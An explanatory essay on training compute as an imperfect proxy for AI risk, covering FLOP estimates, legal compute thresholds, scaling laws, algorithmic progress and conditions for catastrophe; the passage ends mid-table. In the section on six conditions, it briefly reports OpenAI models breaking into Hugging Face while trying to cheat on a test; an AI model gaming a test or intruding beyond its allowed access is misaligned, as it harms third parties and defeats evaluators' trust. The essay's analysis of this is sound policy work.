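# Training compute as an imperfect proxy for AI risk: large models that pose no anticipated danger

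## What training compute is and why regulators use it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Since 2023, governments in the United States and Europe have used this number to decide which models deserve extra scrutiny. A developer whose model exceeds a set figure, called the compute threshold, takes on duties such as testing the model for dangerous abilities or reporting serious incidents. Legislators use training compute as a proxy for risk because it is easy to measure, and because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, and more capable models could do more damage. Both relationships have exceptions, and much of the argument over compute thresholds is about how common those exceptions are.

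A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and its architecture is the way they fit together. Training sets the parameters' values. A language model is trained on text, which the developer first splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The computer uses the model to predict the next token in a stretch of text, compares the prediction with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens in this way. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team at Meta, 2024) separates this first stage, pre-training, from post-training, in which the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and improves particular skills such as coding.

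The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. It is easily confused with FLOPS, operations per second, which chip makers use to measure speed. The law-journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likens compute to the distance a car has travelled rather than its speed. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres a few years ago, can perform about 312 trillion operations per second, or roughly 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed.

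### Counting the operations

For most language models a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working backwards to find out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

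Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in July 2024, is a convenient case because Meta published both numbers. It has 405 billion parameters, and pre-training used 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the figure the Llama Team reports. A single A100 at full speed would need nearly 4,000 years to do that much computation. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, at about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP, so Llama 3.1 405B used about 120 times as much.

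The formula multiplies parameters by data, so a model can count as "large" under these laws without having many parameters. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B has about a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3, but Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, against 300 billion for GPT-3. *UberWeb* (2026) puts its training compute at 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP, which is more than GPT-3's. For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, *UberWeb* counts only the parameters active for a given token in N.

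A developer can also estimate training compute from the hardware used. In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the estimate is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the share of that peak they achieved in practice. One worked example is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours to train on A100s. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, its training compute was about 10^23 FLOP.

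The method for calculating training compute is more settled than the rules for what to include. The European Commission wants developers to include nearly everything that adds to a model's capabilities, including post-training. If a developer has a model write 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, the developer should count the computation used to write all 100, unless the data is public. Developers need not count testing or experiments that only taught the staff something. They also need not count the training of a "parent" model whose outputs are used to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. A small model can therefore benefit from a large computation that its own total excludes.

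In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) favor counting only pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. If fine-tuning counted, anyone who adapted a model would also have to measure its compute again. The first reason holds only while post-training uses little compute relative to pre-training. The European Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. That error is tolerable when the thresholds in use are at least a factor of ten apart, though the estimate for a model near a threshold could fall on either side of it.

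### The thresholds in use

The European threshold is a tenth of the American ones. California, New York and Illinois all use the same figure, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on the same day, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, which set the first threshold of this kind, also set a much lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order on entering office.

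| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 | From 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110, models in general | 10^26 | Revoked |
| US Executive Order 14110, biological-sequence models | 10^23 | Revoked |

Llama 3.1 405B is thus well over the European threshold but well under the American ones. GPT-3 would fall under all of the general thresholds, with about one-thirtieth of the compute needed to reach even the European one. The research group Epoch AI counted 33 publicly disclosed models, from 12 developers, at or above 10^25 FLOP as of June 2025. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) adds that far fewer were above 10^26.

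### Anticipated risk and present harm

Compute thresholds are aimed at "anticipated" risks, which *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 opinion article in Transformer, describes as large-scale harms from capabilities that models do not have yet but may soon acquire. Its examples are a model that substantially helps an amateur build a biological weapon and one that enables catastrophic cyberattacks. Illinois law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine calls the wording virtually identical to that of California's and New York's laws.

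The word "anticipated" reflects how things looked in 2024. In August 2025, as Rijo notes, OpenAI classed the reasoning version of GPT-5 as having "High" capability in biology under its own safety framework. The word is therefore best read as naming a type of harm that regulators try to act on before it happens, even though some of the capabilities involved may already exist.

Other harms already occur and have little to do with how much compute went into a model. Transformer describes compute thresholds as poorly suited to tackling two of them, racial bias and non-consensual sexual imagery. A recruitment tool can discriminate whether the model inside it is large or small, and the image generator in the European Commission's worked example used a hundredth of the compute at which the EU's systemic-risk threshold starts. Heim and Koessler would address bias mainly where people apply a model,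 such as in hiring or education, and would address copyright and privacy through rules for all general-purpose models. They acknowledge that more capable models attract more users, which exposes more people to bias if the outputs are biased. However, counting a model's users would measure that exposure more directly than counting the operations in its training.

### From compute to risk in three links

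Training compute is a count of multiplications, but regulators use it as a proxy for risks such as biological weapons. In Heim and Koessler's account of the reasoning, training compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk.

Loss measures how wrong a model's predictions are. A language model's loss is low when it gives high probability to the tokens that come next. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between a model's training compute and its loss. This is the most reliable of the three links, but it holds only for a given architecture and training method, and a developer who finds a better method reaches the same loss with less compute.

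The link between loss and capability, meaning success at real tasks such as writing a working program, is less predictable. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, regards loss as an excellent research tool. Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training. But loss does not reflect the later reinforcement-learning stage, where models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Capability can also change unexpectedly with more pre-training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of arithmetic, and then performance jumped at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. On a few tasks, larger models did worse than smaller ones, at least for a while.

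How much risk a model's capabilities create depends partly on factors outside the model. Heim and Koessler list the number and skill of the people who want to misuse it, whether the same ability helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope when something goes wrong. They say it is currently impossible to tell whether greater capability raises or lowers the risk of accidents, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes but people rely on it for more important things.

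Each imperfect link weakens the correlation between compute and risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the three correlations is 0.8, which most social scientists would consider strong, and that each quantity affects only the next one along. In a simple linear model, the correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51, and compute would account for roughly a quarter of the variation in risk. Nobody has measured risk well enough to supply real numbers, so this example doesn't estimate how good a proxy compute is. But it makes it easier to see why Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

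### Why regulators put up with a crude measure

Regulators use training compute, despite its limits as a proxy for risk, largely because it is easy to measure. A developer can calculate it as a single number from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from hardware records. Testing properly for dangerous capabilities takes experts and time, and two teams may well reach different conclusions about the same model.

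Companies can also tell before training whether a model will exceed a compute threshold, because large training runs are expensive and carefully planned. The preamble to the EU AI Act relies on this. Regulators can therefore ask for precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft. It would be too late for that if they waited to test the finished model or, later still, to count its users.

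Outsiders may also be able to check training compute if they have the right records. Companies that rent out computing power already bill by the chip-hour, and Heim and Koessler argue that they could confirm a developer's figure without seeing the architecture or the data. Outsiders without such records estimate it poorly. Most leading developers keep their training compute secret, and on 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that people had generally overestimated the company's. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on the statement.

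Because computation costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms, which is perhaps the most politically important merit of using compute. Heim and Koessler estimate that a training run costs about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and $70 million at 10^26, but they count only chip rental for the final run, at a price they call optimistic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost "much more" than $100 million to develop, though its training compute was probably only about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The tenfold ratio between the two estimates is more reliable than either dollar amount. The amount of computation a dollar buys on AI chips has doubled about every two years, so a fixed threshold slowly comes within reach of smaller companies.

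Heim and Koessler add that compute is hard to game. A developer could train a model to do badly on a particular test without making it any weaker in practice, but cutting compute while using the same methods makes the whole model worse. Better algorithms do allow developers to build an equally capable model with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as natural progress rather than evasion, which is fair to the developers, but the regulator still sees a lower compute figure for a model that is just as capable.

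### The claim about harmless large models

These merits do not make compute a measure of danger. The Transformer article defends thresholds as a cheap initial filter for choosing which models to examine, but concedes that "there may be many large models which do not pose these anticipated risks". It concludes that compute alone should not determine whether a developer may deploy a model. That decision should depend on evaluations of whether the model actually poses a risk.

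The article says only that "there may be" large models that pose no anticipated danger, and the closest it comes to an example is GPT-4. At about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, GPT-4 was over the European threshold, and the article treats it as known that models like it could not design a biological weapon. Finding out whether there are many such models requires examining particular models and how hard anyone tried to find the dangerous capability in them. The conclusion about deployment does not depend on there being many. Even if harmless large models turned out to be rare, a rule based only on compute would still hold them back for no good reason, and it would allow any dangerous model that happened to be small.

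## How closely capability follows training compute

Some large models do little and some small ones do a lot, so the value of training compute as a proxy for risk depends on how closely capability follows it. Researchers have worked out the first part of the link between compute and capability, from compute to loss, in the most detail.

### Scaling laws

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to their losses:

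L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A/N^a is the extra loss from having limited parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from having limited data. The researchers estimated the constants from their experiments as E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Because the exponents are small, the extra loss shrinks slowly, and doubling the data removes only about 18% of B/D^b.

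Loss here is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A loss of 1.85 corresponds to a typical probability of about 16%.

Compute enters through C ≈ 6 × N × D. A developer with a fixed budget has to choose between more parameters and more data, and the choice affects the loss. Here are two ways to spend 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold:

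| | 70 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 23.8 trillion | 1.67 trillion |
| Penalty for limited parameters | 0.083 | 0.034 |
| Penalty for limited data | 0.074 | 0.155 |
| Loss | 1.847 | 1.879 |

The trillion-parameter model has too little data for its size. A better-balanced model, with 41 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens, would reach the same loss of 1.879 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The poor balance wastes roughly two-thirds of the compute. For comparison, increasing training compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, the American threshold, lowers a well-balanced model's loss from about 1.85 to 1.80.

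In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues re-estimated the constants behind these figures from the same experiments and got noticeably different ones. With their constants, the two losses are 1.925 and 1.920, and the trillion-parameter model does slightly better, so the threefold waste could be an artefact of the original fit. In both fits, loss still falls smoothly as parameters or data grow, and compute determines it only approximately.

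### From loss to scores on tasks

Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text. Most of those tokens are irrelevant to any given skill, so two models with equal losses can differ a lot in their ability at chemistry or programming. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker points out that small models already learn the common patterns well. Extra scale helps most with rare material, which has little effect on the average.

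Scoring only the final answer can also make a smooth improvement in prediction look like the sudden arrival of a skill. A model that gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 80% of the time will finish correctly about 11% of the time, but at 95% per step it will finish correctly about 60% of the time. This may partly explain GPT-3's apparent jump in arithmetic. Hooker notes that performance at writing code has followed a fairly predictable curve across ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have scaled erratically. Many published scaling laws also rest on fewer than 100 models, because each data point requires a training run.

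Measuring capability across many tasks smooths out some of this. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). They gave each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty number on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the expected score rises along an S-shaped curve as capability increases relative to difficulty. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index. Training compute is not an input to the index, so the index can be used as a fair test of how closely capability follows compute.

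A single score for overall capability describes most models well but not perfectly. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on a test of repairing real software than its overall capability predicted, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a benchmark that involves images. Even a carefully measured compute figure could not predict both results. Ho and colleagues take these deviations as weak evidence that developers optimise for different things.

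### Algorithmic progress

Estimates of how fast better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability are surprisingly close. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, sets three of them side by side:

- Epoch AI estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, or 2.8-fold a year. That estimate comes from a regression on models released between 2012 and 2023, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 5 to 14 months.
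- Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed about fourfold a year in 2025.
- Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, got about threefold a year from the prices of openly available models, after dividing out the falling price of hardware.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) gives a fourth estimate, based on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning. Matching a late-2024 model's score in early 2023 would have taken 7.5 times as much compute, a rate of about 3.4-fold a year. The estimate covers only methods that spread across the whole field.

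If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, one that needs 10^25 FLOP today would need about 10^24 in two years, so a fixed threshold becomes outdated. But threefold is an average, and the rate varies widely. Among major developers, the compute needed to score a modest 15% on MMLU-Pro (adjusted for guessing) fell 50-fold over the period. With small developers included, it fell nearly 8,000-fold, but that figure depends on the single most efficient small model in the data, so I would not read it as a general rate. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress is higher than earlier ones but broadly consistent with them.

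The price of using AI has fallen faster still. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The cost falls fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later.

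Roodman and Bye's figure of 13-fold a year is for the cost of running a model, which depends on chip prices and profit margins as well as on the model, so it would be a mistake to use it in an argument about training compute. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for a given performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but only about threefold once they removed the effects of competition and hardware.

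Price measures also differ from one another. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracked posted prices across 3,208 models and 86 providers and found that, adjusted for quality, they fell by only about half each year. The price of a completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models use many more tokens. When Zhu removed benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the index moved by 0.49 log points a year, against a headline figure of 0.73. For training compute, the best-supported range is three- to fourfold a year, though a true rate of twofold or fivefold is plausible.

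### Better data and stronger teachers

Better data reduces the compute needed for training. If a developer can delete half the training text without hurting the model, the compute halves, because it is proportional to the amount of data. Hooker cites many studies in which developers managed with smaller models or less data by removing duplicates, pruning weak examples or training on the most useful examples first. Researchers have no agreed figure for the total saving, because it varies with the quality of the original data and they rarely change the data while holding everything else constant.

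Distillation can save more compute. A smaller "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a stronger "teacher" model gave to all the possible next tokens. This provides much more information per token than ordinary pre-training, which shows the model only the token that actually came next. A 2025 article by writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters and about 3% as much training compute. Meta also used distillation for the smaller models in its Llama 4 family.

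Distillation requires a teacher model that has already been trained with more compute, so it mainly copies existing capabilities into models that need less compute, rather than advancing the frontier.

### Reinforcement learning and time to think

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems and the training process rewards answers that turn out to be right. Developers apply it after pre-training to produce "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. The gain for the compute spent has been very large. The Epoch AI and DeepMind writers compare OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1, set to high effort:

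| | GPT-4o | o1 (high) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition problems) | 50% | 95% |

They guess that the reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, though they aren't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o. By the Hoffmann formula, using 10% more compute for pre-training would lower the loss of the 70-billion-parameter model above by about 0.002, too little for anyone to notice.

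DeepSeek's R1-Zero is better documented. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. That training used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training, already more than Heim and Koessler's 14% maximum for fine-tuning. The Epoch AI and DeepMind researchers estimate that compute for reasoning training grows tenfold every three to five months, while compute for pre-training grows four- to fivefold a year. The faster growth can't last long, but even a short period of it would be enough to make post-training the larger part of total compute.

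Frontier models have improved faster since reasoning methods arrived. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Some of that 8-point difference may come from larger training runs rather than from reasoning.

Part of o1's advantage also came from the computation it used while answering. A developer or user can let a model write a longer chain of reasoning, or have it produce many answers and keep the best one, without changing the training total. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 70-billion-parameter model that writes 100,000 tokens on one problem uses roughly 1.4 × 10^16 FLOP. That is about a billionth of the compute in a 10^25 FLOP training run, but it may determine whether the model solves the problem.

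Similarly, a model with web search or a place to run code can do things that the same model can't do alone. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that enhancements available after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. Heim and Koessler correctly describe this estimate as equivalent compute, but Hooker presents it as a 5- to 20-fold gain in performance, which would be a much stronger claim. The estimate predates reasoning models, so it may well be too low now.

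### How much of the variation compute explains

The best recent statistical evidence on how closely capability follows compute comes from a study by Mertens and colleagues. They regressed MMLU-Pro scores on training compute, release period and developer, then divided the variation in scores among these factors. Compute explained 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% across models from major developers. The developer's identity accounted for 14–34%, depending on the sample, and progress shared by the whole field for 3–10%. The remaining 32–47% came from differences between individual models.

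They also report a much higher figure, that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. This is the share of the predicted score that came from compute for the best-scoring model of each period, not a correlation across frontier models. The share was 77% for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the best of the first period, and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best of the last. Training compute at the top grew almost 5,000-fold in between, so compute's large share is not surprising. The figure explains how the frontier moved over time, but a regulator can't use it to determine which of two frontier models is more capable.

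The regression groups models into periods of nine to twelve months. Among models from the same developer and period, a tenfold increase in compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. Even among these models, efficiency varies widely. A model at the 90th percentile of efficiency gets as much out of its compute as a model at the 10th percentile would get out of 41 times more. With the same training compute, two such models might score 65% and 35%.

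These numbers allow a rough calculation of how often the model with more compute is the better one. Assume that the leftover differences follow a bell curve. For two models from the same developer and period:

| Difference in training compute | Chance that the larger-compute model scores higher |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 63% |
| 3-fold | 70% |
| 10-fold | 87% |
| 1,000-fold | Over 99.9% |

Training compute is a good guide to which of two models is more capable when the difference in compute is large, but it is not much better than chance when the difference is twofold. It is less reliable when the models come from different developers, because some use compute more efficiently than others. Mertens and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, and that Microsoft used it about 60 times as efficiently. If methods improve 3.4-fold a year, two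 years of improvement are worth more than a tenfold increase in compute, so a new model should on average beat a two-year-old one that used ten times as much.

These findings are tentative. The 41-fold gap between efficient and inefficient models comes from one test, MMLU-Pro, and on competition mathematics the gap was 186-fold. Some of the compute figures are outsiders' estimates, which have generally been too high for Anthropic's models. The data stop in March 2025, when reasoning models were only six months old. Ho and colleagues already ranked OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini above GPT-4.5. A regression on 2026 models would probably give compute a smaller share, at least if it counted only pre-training.

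### Which operations count

The compute figure depends on what the developer includes, which the statistics do not account for. President Biden's executive order used a broader count than Heim and Koessler's but a narrower one than the European Commission's. According to the Epoch AI and DeepMind writers, the order added post-training but left out synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote for use in training.

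In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose counting everything the developer spends on a project, including abandoned training runs and any teacher model. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave out discarded runs and repeated computations. They regard these exclusions as loopholes. They give the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct development costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of the stronger model from which V3 had learned.

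A hypothetical model shows how much the total can vary. Its developer spends 8 × 10^24 FLOP on pre-training and a tenth as much on post-training. Synthetic data takes a quarter as much as pre-training, roughly the share for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on such data. Abandoned runs take another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the teacher model took 4 × 10^25.

| What the developer counts | Running total (FLOP) |
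|---|---|
| Pre-training only (Heim and Koessler) | 8.0 × 10^24 |
| Plus post-training (Biden order) | 8.8 × 10^24 |
| Plus synthetic data (European rules) | 1.08 × 10^25 |
| Plus abandoned runs | 1.38 × 10^25 |
| Plus the teacher (Casper and colleagues) | 5.38 × 10^25 |

The model is the same in every row, but its compute total crosses the European threshold only from the third row down. Even the widest count depends on who released the teacher model. Casper and colleagues would exempt resources that other developers have released openly, because nobody can reliably trace what went into them. If the teacher were somebody else's open model, the total would fall from 5.38 × 10^25 back to 1.38 × 10^25, though the student would be just as capable. They would still count anything the same developer had released in the previous six months or so, since otherwise a company could publish a half-finished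 model and restart its count from zero.

They would also exempt work purely to reduce risk, such as removing illegal material from the training data or teaching the model to refuse criminal requests. Otherwise a compute threshold would penalise developers for reducing risk. To prevent abuse of the exemptions, they want developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor can check.

I doubt that a more complete count of training compute is necessarily a better proxy for capability. An abandoned run may add little or nothing to the finished model, so counting it makes evasion harder without making the total more informative. Counting the compute used to train a teacher model probably does help, because the student's ability partly comes from the teacher. Reinforcement learning is harder to account for, because each operation has recently added far more capability than an operation in pre-training,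 and a plain sum gives them equal weight. Nobody yet knows the right weights, and they would change with the methods.

### Hooker's critique and the reply

Hooker argued in July 2024 that compute thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and performance keeps changing, nobody can predict which abilities will appear at which scale, and the rules did not specify what to count. Hooker added that no government had given a scientific reason for choosing 10^25 or 10^26 rather than another number. Safety training further weakens compute as a proxy for risk, since a model that refuses dangerous requests gets the same compute figure as an otherwise identical model that doesn't.

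Hooker's main evidence is that small models were beating much larger ones. On a public leaderboard, the best average score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Meta's Llama 3 8B easily outperformed Falcon 180B, an older model with over 22 times as many parameters.

These comparisons are weaker than they appear because they use parameters, while the laws use compute. Llama 3 8B has about a twenty-second as many parameters as Falcon 180B, but it used about a fifth as much compute, because Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, compared with 3.5 trillion for Falcon. The proxy still fails in this case, but by less than the parameter counts suggest. The leaderboard comparison also sets the best small models against any large model that did badly, so it shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are.

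Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker's essay "lacks nuance" about what thresholds are for. They expect better algorithms to weaken the proxy only gradually, and they want to use compute only to select models for a closer look. This use requires only that the most capable general-purpose models at a given time tend to be those trained with the most compute. Mertens and colleagues' results mostly support this. Capability followed compute more closely among major developers than in the field as a whole, and the frontier advanced mainly through larger training runs.

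More recent evidence gives Hooker's argument more support. The essay named computation at answer time and training on the outputs of stronger models as sources of capability that compute thresholds would miss. Shortly afterward, reasoning models made computation at answer time central to the industry. Anthropic's disclosure that it advanced the frontier in 2026 with less than 10^26 FLOP also supports the argument.

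I think Heim and Koessler and Hooker are mostly comparing different things. Heim and Koessler's case is strongest for models released at about the same time by leading developers, where a model trained with ten times the compute is usually more capable. Hooker's examples mostly compare new models with old ones and careful developers with less careful ones, and in those cases a tenfold difference in compute may not indicate any difference in capability. A legal threshold has to work for those comparisons too, because it applies a number chosen several years ago to this year's models.

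## Why a capable model need not be a dangerous one

Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger. Before a model contributes to a catastrophe, several things have to go wrong together.

### Six conditions for a catastrophe

To help with an attack, a model needs the relevant knowledge or a way to get it. Researchers often test for this with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-choice questions on knowledge close to that needed for biological, chemical and computer attacks. According to *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced the test, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the steps that lead to a weapon. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) likewise cautions that Beam's lower score on the chemistry questions, 62.4% against 77% for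 Kimi K3 and 78% for GLM-5.3, both Chinese models, doesn't directly establish that Beam would be less useful for misusing chemicals.

To be dangerous, a model must also be able to act over many steps. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested this in their July 2026 *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished one attempt in ten, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. Another test used 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the best models managed to run arbitrary code in 20 cases on average. Kimi K3 never did, but it scored 32% because the test gives credit for the earlier stages of an attack.

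Small differences in reliability compound over many steps, as in multi-step arithmetic. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish a 32-step task about 19% of the time. At 99% per step, it would finish about 72% of the time.

Whether a model is dangerous also depends on its tools, such as a network connection, a place to run code or, for biology, a laboratory and someone to work in it. UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 its first foothold in the network, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

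For a capable model to be dangerous, somebody must also want to do harm with it, unless the model has a harmful tendency of its own, as when OpenAI models broke into the company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal on terrorism published at West Point, distinguishes whether a model has dangerous knowledge from whether it is willing to give that knowledge to a terrorist. It notes that nobody appears to be planning to measure the second systematically.

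The last two conditions are that safeguards fail and that society cannot absorb the attack. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests. However, the simulated network had no active defenders, imposed no penalty for setting off alarms and contained a route its designers had deliberately included. UK AISI and CAISI therefore conclude only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has access.

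### Multiplying the conditions

If the six conditions were independent, the probability of a catastrophe would be the product of their probabilities. Here is an example with invented numbers for one model over one year:

| Condition | Capable model | Unlimited compute | Unlimited compute, knowledge removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has the knowledge | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| It can carry out all the steps | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
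| It has the tools | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A user or the model turns to harm | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Safeguards fail | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Society cannot absorb the attack | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| **All six together** | **0.22%** | **0.48%** | **0.005%** |

In this example, compute affects only the first two conditions. Making both certain roughly doubles the risk, and removing the knowledge then cuts it a hundredfold. A model trained with any amount of compute can therefore pose very little risk if the probability of one of the other conditions is close to zero.

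That conclusion holds even if the conditions aren't independent, because all six can't hold more often than the rarest of them does. Independence matters much more when several factors are moderately small and none is close to zero. Six conditions with a probability of 10% each would coincide one time in a million if they were independent, but 10% of the time if the same circumstances brought about all six. The correct method is to multiply conditional probabilities, such as the probability that safeguards fail given that a skilled attacker is already trying to get past them.

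Several of these conditions tend to occur together. Access to tools makes a model more likely to have the necessary knowledge, since with a search engine it can look up facts it never learned. A more capable model is better at long tasks and attracts more people who want to misuse it. When a developer publishes a model's weights (its parameters, which anyone can then download), more people can use the model and strip out its safeguards, and the developer can't recall it. It is hard to argue that none of a model's many millions of users is malicious, so that factor can be small only if the developer restricts access.

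Greater capability can also reduce risk, because defenders can use the same models to find and fix flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected companies its Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, to secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) counted the serious software flaws that 21 large organisations disclosed, and found that the number was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. Some of the increase may reflect heavier spending on the search rather than a better model, since Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use. Either way, attackers can't use flaws that defenders have already fixed, so greater capability can make society better at absorbing attacks if defenders get it first and fix the flaws quickly.

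### Removing hazardous biology from the training data

The table's last column is based on the assumption that a developer can remove dangerous knowledge and leave the rest of the model intact. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models from scratch with and without text on hazardous biology. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers estimated the training compute at about 3.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of GPT-3's. The usual formula gives only 2.3 × 10^22, mainly because it doesn't count calculations that their software repeated to save memory.

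The researchers flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of suspect terms, about 8% of the main training text. Their strictest filter removed all the flagged documents, while a milder version removed only those that a small language model classified as hazardous. They repeated slightly more of the remaining text for the models trained on filtered data, so that all the models trained on the same number of tokens. Even the filter that used the most compute added less than 1% to the training compute.

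WMDP is easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of its biology questions right. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second version, they scored each answer separately, so that the model couldn't compare the choices. These are the results for the strictest filter:

| Test | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
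| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, answers scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
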